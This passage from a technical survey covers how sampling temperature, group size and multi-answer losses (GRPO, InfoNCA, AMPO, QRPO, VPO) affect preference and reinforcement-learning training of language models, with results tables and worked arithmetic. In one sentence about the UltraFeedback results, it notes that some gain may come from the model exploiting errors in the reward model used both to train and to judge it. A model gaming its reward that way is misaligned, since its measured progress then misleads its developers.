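On the hard problems, raising the temperature to 1.1 helped only with many samples, and at 1.2 the loss of quality outweighed any benefit at every sample count. These problems are only part of a set of 200, so the five-point gain at T = 1.1 represents fewer than ten problems and could be partly luck, but the drop at 1.2 is much too large to be luck. On problems of medium difficulty, T = 1 was best throughout, with 85.3% solved in 128 attempts, compared with 80.2% at T = 1.1.

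SPL's lead also depends on the sampling method. With min-p sampling, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL on the hard MATH problems.

For a single problem with a right-or-wrong reward, the best temperature is the one with the highest chance of success per sample, regardless of how many samples are drawn. For a set of problems of varying difficulty, the best temperature depends on the number of samples. Suppose a higher temperature lowers the success rate on an easy problem from 50% to 40% but raises it on a hard one from 0.5% to 1%. With one sample per problem, the average success rate falls from 25% to 21%. With 128 samples per problem, the easy problem is almost certain to be solved at either temperature, and the chance of solving the hard one rises from 47% to 72%.

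### Reward diversity after reinforcement learning

Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) measured diversity in reward directly in *Vector Policy Optimization*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Each answer gets four scores for citing the right paragraphs and one for the final answer. The table compares the model before and after training at T = 0.7. Overall scores are between 0 and 1.

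| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of three with more than one distinct reward vector | 45.4% | 10.8% |
| Distinct reward vectors among 30 answers | 4.04 | 1.33 |
| Of these, vectors with at least half the maximum score | 0.88 | 1.09 |
| Best score among 3 answers | 0.310 | 0.711 |
| Best score among 30 answers | 0.423 | 0.728 |

Training made the model far better, but extra samples then added little. Going from three answers to 30 raised the best score by 0.113 before training and by only 0.017 afterwards. Since the average was 1.33 distinct score vectors per question, all 30 answers must have had the same scores for at least two-thirds of the questions. Those answers can't form a preference pair based on this reward.

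Almost all the lost variety was among poor answers, since the number of distinct vectors scoring at least half the maximum rose slightly. Losing poor answers does little harm to best-of-n, but a preference pair needs a worse answer to reject.

Raising the temperature restored little of the gain from sampling. In separate runs, raising T from 0.7 to 1.5 increased the GRPO model's best score among 30 answers from 0.767 to 0.788 on MuSiQue and from 0.251 to 0.273 on EUREQA, a test of chained reasoning. The average score of a single MuSiQue answer stayed at 0.735, so the higher temperature did no visible harm there. Training had probably made the model so confident that even T = 1.5 seldom changed anything important. The DPO model was already failing on GSM8K at T = 1.2, so a temperature that is safe for one model can be too high for another.

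The paper's method, VPO, has the model write three answers in sequence, seeing the earlier ones as it writes each new one. It scores the set under many random weightings of the rewards, so answers with different strengths earn credit. After this training, 85.3% of groups of three had more than one reward vector, and the best score among 30 answers reached 0.832. Much of this variety comes from the model seeing its earlier answers, which independent sampling doesn't allow.

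### What narrowing means for later rounds

After the first round, online DPO samples from a model whose answers may have become less diverse through earlier training. Repeated answers alone would lower the best reward only slightly. If 35% of 128 samples are repeats, about 83 distinct answers remain. Assuming their scores are independent and normally distributed, the expected best score falls only from 2.59 to 2.44 standard deviations above the mean.

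A smaller reward spread does much more harm, because it reduces the gain from sampling proportionally at every n. If training halves the spread, it takes about 60 samples to get as far above the mean reward as five did before. The remaining differences between samples are also more likely to be in wording, which makes the preference labels less reliable.

How much the spread shrinks depends on the task. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback prompts, with ArmoRM as the reward model. The last column shows the gain from taking the best of 50 answers.

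| | Average score of one answer | Best of 50 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 0.700 | 0.741 | 0.041 |
| After GRPO | 0.741 | 0.779 | 0.038 |

One answer from the trained model scored as well as the best of 50 from the original, yet taking the best of 50 from the trained model still raised the score by nearly as much as it had before training. If the gain is proportional to the spread, the spread shrank by about 7%, and six samples would now give the gain that five gave before. The results may differ from those on MuSiQue partly because a model can get full marks for citations on every attempt, whereas ArmoRM gives almost every text a slightly different score. Some of those differences may reflect only style. ArmoRM was also both the training reward and the measure of success, so some of the improvement may come from exploiting its errors.

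A later round may need only a small adjustment for chat data, but tasks with right-or-wrong rewards may run out of usable pairs. A developer can check for this before each round by sampling answers to a few hundred prompts at several temperatures, then measuring the reward spread and the share of incoherent answers. If the spread stays near zero at every temperature that gives coherent answers, adding new prompts that the model sometimes gets wrong is likely to help more than drawing extra samples.

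### A hotter intent and a cooler answer

*Intent Factored Generation* samples a statement of intent at a higher temperature than the answer, which varies the meaning without raising the temperature of the whole text. The intent can be just a few keywords. Changing one of them can change what the whole answer says, whereas changing one word in an ordinary answer often just rephrases it.

A short intent also gives errors fewer chances to occur. In the earlier example with 50,000 senseless tokens, a 300-token answer sampled at T = 1.2 almost certainly contains at least one of them, but a ten-token intent has only a 14% chance of containing one. Writing the remaining 290 tokens at T = 0.8 adds about 0.2%.

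Tests on 182 coding problems measured the effect of writing an intent separately from the effect of sampling it at a higher temperature. The intents were comments placed before every few lines of code. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| Method | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 34 | 45 | 48 |
| Intents at the same temperature as the code | 31 | 47 | 52 |
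| Intents at a higher temperature | 30 | 50 | 55 |

With ten attempts, about half of the gain came from writing intents and the rest from sampling them at a higher temperature, though these are differences of three or four problems. The best temperatures were 0.73 for the intent and 0.60 for the code, compared with 0.52 for ordinary sampling.

For instruction tuning, the researchers had a Llama model add keywords to every assistant turn in a fixed dataset of human preferences. They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B on the modified data, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. At every level of diversity in meaning, its answers received higher rewards than those of a model trained with DPO on the same data without keywords. On 15 measures of undesirable traits such as toxicity and incoherence, it matched or beat that model on nine and did worse on six.

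These results measure how varied a trained model's answers are, not how useful they are as training data. In an on-policy pipeline, the developer would have to decide whether to keep the intent in the preference pair. Keeping it trains the model to write intents, while removing it makes the data less on-policy, because the model might seldom have written the remaining answer from the prompt alone.

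The paper also states that, for reasoning tasks, the method needs a reliable way to check answers. Neither the method nor ordinary sampling brought training gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where a random guess is right a quarter of the time. A reward model is also an imperfect check, and a more varied pool gives it more kinds of answers to score wrongly.

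## Training methods that learn from every sample

A pipeline that samples 200 answers to a prompt and trains on only the best and worst discards the other 198, which affect training only by determining how extreme the chosen two are. Other methods use all the answers, either by training on each one or by comparing each with the rest.

When a method compares each answer with the pool's average score, more samples make that average more accurate. The average score of n answers typically differs from the model's true average by 1/√n standard deviations, which is 0.45 for five answers, 0.22 for 20 and 0.07 for 200. Each extra sample reduces the error by less than the one before, but a larger pool doesn't make the training data more extreme.

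### Four scored answers instead of two

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, extended DPO to any number of scored answers. Their loss, InfoNCA, converts the reward scores of K answers into target shares that sum to 1, and trains the implicit rewards to produce the same shares:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}\, \log \frac{e^{\hat r(y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r(y_j)}}$$

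Here r_i is the reward model's score, r̂ is the implicit reward, and α controls how strongly the targets favour the best answer. When α is close to zero, the loss is the DPO loss for two answers and, for more than two, the contrastive loss that Jin and colleagues used on four to ten answers.

All implicit rewards start at zero, so the model's initial share for each answer is 1/K. The first update pushes each implicit reward up or down by its target share minus 1/K. For the five answers about the blue sky, the pushes are:

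| Score | DPO, best versus worst | InfoNCA, α near 0 | InfoNCA, α = 0.5 | InfoNCA, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | +0.50 | +0.80 | +0.53 | +0.28 |
| 1.1 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.16 | −0.09 |
| −0.6 | −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.16 |

Under InfoNCA, the initial push against any one answer is at most 1/K, where K is the number of answers in the pool. With 200 answers, that is 0.005, so a single incoherent answer has little effect. In a DPO pair, the initial push against the rejected answer is always 0.5.

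Chen and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, where each prompt has four answers from other models, rated by GPT-4. They always kept the top-rated answer and varied how many of the others they included. They also tested NCA, a related loss designed to stop the probability of the best answer from falling during training. The table gives MT-bench scores multiplied by ten and AlpacaEval win rates.

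| Answers per prompt | InfoNCA, MT-bench | InfoNCA, AlpacaEval | NCA, MT-bench | NCA, AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.8 | 90.7 | 73.2 | 89.9 | 81.9 |
| 3 | 75.9 | 90.2 | 73.3 | 90.3 | 82.4 |
| 4 | 76.3 | 92.4 | 75.2 | 90.3 | 83.5 |

The gain of 1.6 points is small for benchmarks this noisy, but all four measures were higher with four answers than with two. The best answer was the same throughout, so any real gain must come from the added lower-rated answers.

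DPO can also use all four answers if it trains on several pairs per prompt. Human raters compared models trained this way with one trained by ordinary DPO, which pairs the best answer with a random other one. The model trained on the best answer paired with each of the other three won 58.1% of comparisons, about as many as InfoNCA (56.9%) and NCA (59.4%). The model trained on all six possible pairs won 48.1%, so the extra pairs didn't seem to help. Chen and colleagues call the six-pair version harmful, but with 80 MT-bench prompts that result is close to a tie, and scores on the two automatic benchmarks hardly changed.

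Chen and colleagues point out that InfoNCA provably leads to the best possible model under ideal conditions, while a sum of DPO losses has no such guarantee. The first update suggests a more concrete reason. With three pairs, the answers are pushed up or down in the same proportions as under InfoNCA with α near zero. With all six pairs, the second-best answer is chosen twice and rejected once, so training raises it a third as strongly as the best. The worst answer is pushed down as strongly as the best is pushed up, as in an ordinary pair.

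### Selecting rejected answers that cover the pool

Training on every answer in a large pool takes a lot of memory and computation, and many of the answers are near-copies. *AMPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) sampled 32 answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct at temperature 0.8 and trained on a subset of them. The best answer was the only chosen one, and several others were used as rejected answers.

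They compared three ways of picking the rejected answers. Bottom-k takes the lowest-scoring ones. Coreset groups the answers by meaning and takes the worst from each group. Opt-Select tries to choose rejected answers so that every poor answer is close in meaning to one of them. It assumes that lowering the probability of one answer also lowers that of similar ones. Kim and colleagues observed a related effect when an answer similar to the chosen one gained probability.

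| Method | LC win rate | Plain win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.4% | 28.4% | 26.9% |
| SimPO, best versus worst | 47.6% | 44.7% | 34.6% |
| AMPO, Bottom-k | 50.8% | 50.5% | 35.3% |
| AMPO, Opt-Select | 51.6% | 51.2% | 37.9% |
| AMPO, Coreset | 52.4% | 52.1% | 39.4% |

The AMPO runs used a different loss from the SimPO run, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the benefit of several rejected answers. Bottom-k and Coreset differ only in their rejected answers, so comparing them is cleaner. Coreset was ahead by 1.6 points in LC win rate, which is within the noise, and by 4.1 on Arena-Hard, which is suggestive. None of the three beat the 53.7% LC win rate that Meng, Xia and Chen published for SimPO with five samples. However, Meng, Xia and Chen used a different reward model, and their plain win rate and Arena-Hard score were lower than Coreset's.

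Using several rejected answers could still protect against broken ones. If 1% of answers are broken and score lowest, the worst of 32 is broken for 28% of prompts, but the second-worst for only 4%. For those 28%, a best-versus-worst pair would have only a broken rejected answer, whereas Bottom-k would usually include readable ones too.

Gupta and colleagues also report that performance tended to fall as the sampling temperature rose from 0 to 1. At T = 0 all 32 answers would be identical, so they probably varied the temperature during evaluation, not during data generation.

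### Scoring one answer by its quantile

DPO needs pairs of answers to cancel the term in its reward equation that depends only on the prompt. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) introduces a method, QRPO, that computes this term exactly and can therefore train on single answers.

The pipeline first samples n reference answers to each prompt from the starting model and scores them. It then replaces each training answer's score with its quantile, the share of reference answers that score the same or lower. If the five answers about the blue sky are the reference answers, an answer with a score of 1.0 has a quantile of 0.6, because three of the five score lower.

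For continuous scores, the quantiles of the model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution looked like. The prompt term then becomes a constant, and each answer with quantile q has a fixed target for its implicit reward:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = q - \beta \log\!\big[\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)\big]$$

With β = 0.1, the constant is 0.77. An answer at the top of the range should become ten times as probable, one at a quantile of 0.77 should keep its probability, and one at 0.6 should fall to 18% of its original probability. An answer below all the reference answers should become about 2,200 times less probable.

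This avoids several problems of large pools. Training stops pushing an answer once it reaches its target, while the DPO loss can keep falling as the two answers move apart. An incoherent answer with an extremely low score has the same quantile as any other bottom-ranked answer. The reward model's scale also doesn't matter, so ArmoRM's tiny score differences and Skywork's large ones are treated alike.

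More reference answers make the quantile estimate more accurate. Near the middle of the range, its standard error with n reference answers is 0.5/√n, which is 0.29 for three answers and 0.11 for 20. The effect of an error depends on β, because the target for the log ratio of probabilities is the implicit reward divided by β. An error of 0.11 in the quantile shifts the target log ratio by 1.1 when β is 0.1 and by 37 when β is 0.003.

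Matrenok and colleagues varied the number of reference answers while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When the training answers came from the starting model, the average reward after training rose steadily with more reference answers. (The paper calls these answers off-policy because the model changes during training.) When the answers came from a stronger model, one or three reference answers were enough for nearly the full result. The stronger model's answers score higher than almost all the reference answers, so their quantiles are close to 1 however many reference answers there are.

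Which model's answers worked better also depended on β, the strength of regularisation, as the calculation suggests. At β = 0.1, relatively few reference answers were enough for the model's own answers to give better results than the stronger model's. At β = 0.003, the stronger model's answers gave the best results overall, and the model's own answers came close only with many reference answers.

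In the main comparison, QRPO used only one or three reference answers. On UltraFeedback, it gave the Llama model a length-controlled win rate of 49.8%, compared with 39.4% for DPO and 47.0% for SimPO, but all three methods tied at 38.8% on Mistral-7B-Instruct. QRPO can therefore do well without many reference answers, though its advantage over pairwise methods depends on the model.

### The group-relative advantage

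Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used reinforcement learning method for tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and code. The model samples a group of n answers to a prompt, and each answer's reward R_i becomes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_n)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_n)}$$

An update then makes the tokens in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Each answer in a group therefore serves as a training example and as part of the baseline for the others. The updated model samples new groups, and the process repeats.

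With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a group of eight gives these advantages:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | none | 0 if all wrong |

When all eight answers in a group are right, the advantages are also zero because every reward equals the mean. Such groups provide no signal about which answers are better. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed them from training batches because they can still affect other terms in the loss and make training less stable.

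If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of n samples contains both correct and incorrect answers with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is the same for p and 1 − p, so very easy problems produce mixed groups as rarely as very hard ones.

| Success rate | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 10% or 90% | 34% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% or 99% | 4% | 8% | 47% |

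Larger groups make a larger share of problems usable, but a fixed budget then covers fewer problems. With 512 answers and a success rate of 10%, groups of four give about 44 mixed groups, groups of eight give 36 and groups of 64 give eight. On a fixed budget, the reasons to use larger groups are therefore more accurate comparisons or a shortage of suitable problems.

Some pipelines select suitable problems before training, as Pilot-Commit does with its pilot samples. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) generated six answers for each of 677 training examples and kept the 61 examples whose answers disagreed. Training on those 61 gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.88, against 0.87 for all 677. They sampled the six answers at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 to make disagreement more likely,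 and used these answers only to select examples.

### How much larger groups help

Published tests mostly show clear gains up to about eight answers per prompt and smaller or less consistent gains beyond that. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning*, tested group size with VPPO, a variant of GRPO-style training for problems with images. VPPO gives extra weight to answers that depend on the image and trains only on the tokens that depend on it most. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 56.5% with groups of five, 57.5% with eight, 57.4% with 12 and 57.7% with 16. Going from eight to 16 doubled the number of samples for a gain of 0.2 points. On one school-level maths benchmark, however, accuracy kept rising, from 80.7% to 84.2%, so the benefit of larger groups varies somewhat between tasks.

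Liu and colleagues report the largest gains, using GRPO to train models to judge whether content breaks Meta's policies. They don't name the measure in this comparison, but it is probably the share of violations found at 90% precision.

| Task | 8 answers per prompt | 16 answers | 32 answers | 64 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Task 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

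The score on task 2 levels off at 32 answers per prompt, while the score on task 1 almost quadruples between eight and 64. Larger batches may explain much of that increase. In a separate test on task 1, raising the effective batch size from 128 to 1,024 raised the share of violations found at 90% precision from 0.18 to 0.81. If the number of prompts per update stayed the same in the group-size test, larger groups also meant larger batches, and the improvement may have little to do with better comparisons within a group.

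*Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separated some of these effects. The researchers trained three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on 32 maths problems per update. In the simplest version, the model generated one answer per problem and learned from the raw reward. In the next, it generated eight answers to compute the advantage but trained on only the first. The last two versions trained on every answer. The table gives the share of test problems solved on the first attempt.

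| Model and test | One answer, raw reward | One answer, baseline from eight | All eight answers | All 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| OLMo, GSM8K | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, MATH | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Llama, MATH | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, MATH | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

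On average, the baseline added about four points, training on the other seven answers added five, and 56 more answers added three. The paper's headline gain of 0.04 to 0.17 from scaling groups "from 1 to 64" compares the second column with the last. More than half of that average gain came from training on the seven answers that the second version sampled but did not train on.

Accuracy on the training problems rose more than test accuracy over the same range, by 0.10 to 0.26, so some of the benefit of larger groups didn't carry over to new problems.

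Xie and colleagues also kept the total at 256 answers per update and varied the number of answers per problem. Eight answers to each of 32 problems was the best split or close to it in every case. It raised test accuracy by 0.01 to 0.16 compared with one answer to each of 256 problems.

They then tried to generate fewer new answers by computing the baseline partly from stored answers to the same problem. One new answer and seven stored ones gave learning curves that overlapped with those from eight new answers. If this holds up, a slightly outdated baseline is good enough. But this result is hard to reconcile with the table, where training on one answer, with a baseline computed from eight new ones, did worse than training on all eight.

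### Temperature in reinforcement learning

He et al. compared temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 while training models that write long chains of reasoning before answering. At 1.0, test accuracy was lower early in training but eventually improved more. They attribute this to entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. At 0.6, the model entered a low-entropy state immediately on maths problems and soon afterwards on code, so its samples had little variety for it to learn from.

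Larger groups had only a minor effect on entropy, so a developer can't count on extra samples to make up for a temperature that is too low. Drawing more samples from a narrow distribution improves the estimate of its average reward but rarely produces a different way to solve the problem.

The early cost may depend on the model, since NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* found no such cost when it compared 0.6 with 1.2.

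Entropy can also rise too far. When Huang and colleagues trained their baseline without an entropy penalty, entropy rose uncontrollably and the model began to produce gibberish. Average accuracy was 49.0%, compared with 55.0% with the penalty they chose. They attribute the failure to the coarse reward, which reinforces every token of an answer that happens to end correctly, including nonsensical ones. A higher sampling temperature would probably have made this worse.

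Mixing temperatures within one GRPO group would reward the model for writing more predictable text, as a preference pair drawn at two temperatures does. Suppose four answers sampled at a low temperature are right 60% of the time and four at a high temperature are right 40% of the time. GRPO subtracts the group average of 50% and divides by the standard deviation of about 0.5, so the low-temperature answers have an average advantage of about +0.2 and the high-temperature answers about −0.2. Unless the training code corrects for this, the model learns to write more predictable text as well as better solutions. Comparing each answer only with others sampled at the same temperature would remove that bias. This follows from the formula and is not an experimental result.

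### What carries over to preference pairs

Both kinds of training need answers that differ in quality, so dropping prompts whose answers are all equally good makes sense for both. Group sizes don't transfer directly, because the gains level off for different reasons. In GRPO, they level off at eight or 16 answers because the baseline is already fairly accurate and the gradient fairly stable. With best-versus-worst pairs, they level off at five, partly because the worst answer becomes less useful as more are sampled.

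Checkable rewards make a large pool safer. When all the answers to a prompt are equally correct, a correctness test gives them the same reward, and the update is zero. A learned reward model almost never gives identical scores, and GRPO divides each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation. If ArmoRM's scores for eight equally good answers differ by a few thousandths, their advantages are as large as if the answers differed greatly in quality, and the model trains on noise.

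GRPO and single-pass DPO also differ in when they sample. GRPO samples from the updated model throughout training, so a temperature that preserves variety early on affects which responses the model can produce later. Single-pass DPO generates its pairs only once, so there are no later samples for the temperature to affect. The results of He and colleagues are therefore more relevant to online DPO with many rounds than to single-pass DPO.

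For large pools, the most important difference is probably how the methods treat bad answers. Suppose again that 1% of answers are broken, and that half of all answers are wrong, including the broken ones. In GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, broken answers make up about 2% of the negative examples at any group size. In best-versus-worst pairs, they make up 5% of the rejected answers with five samples per prompt and 87% with 200.
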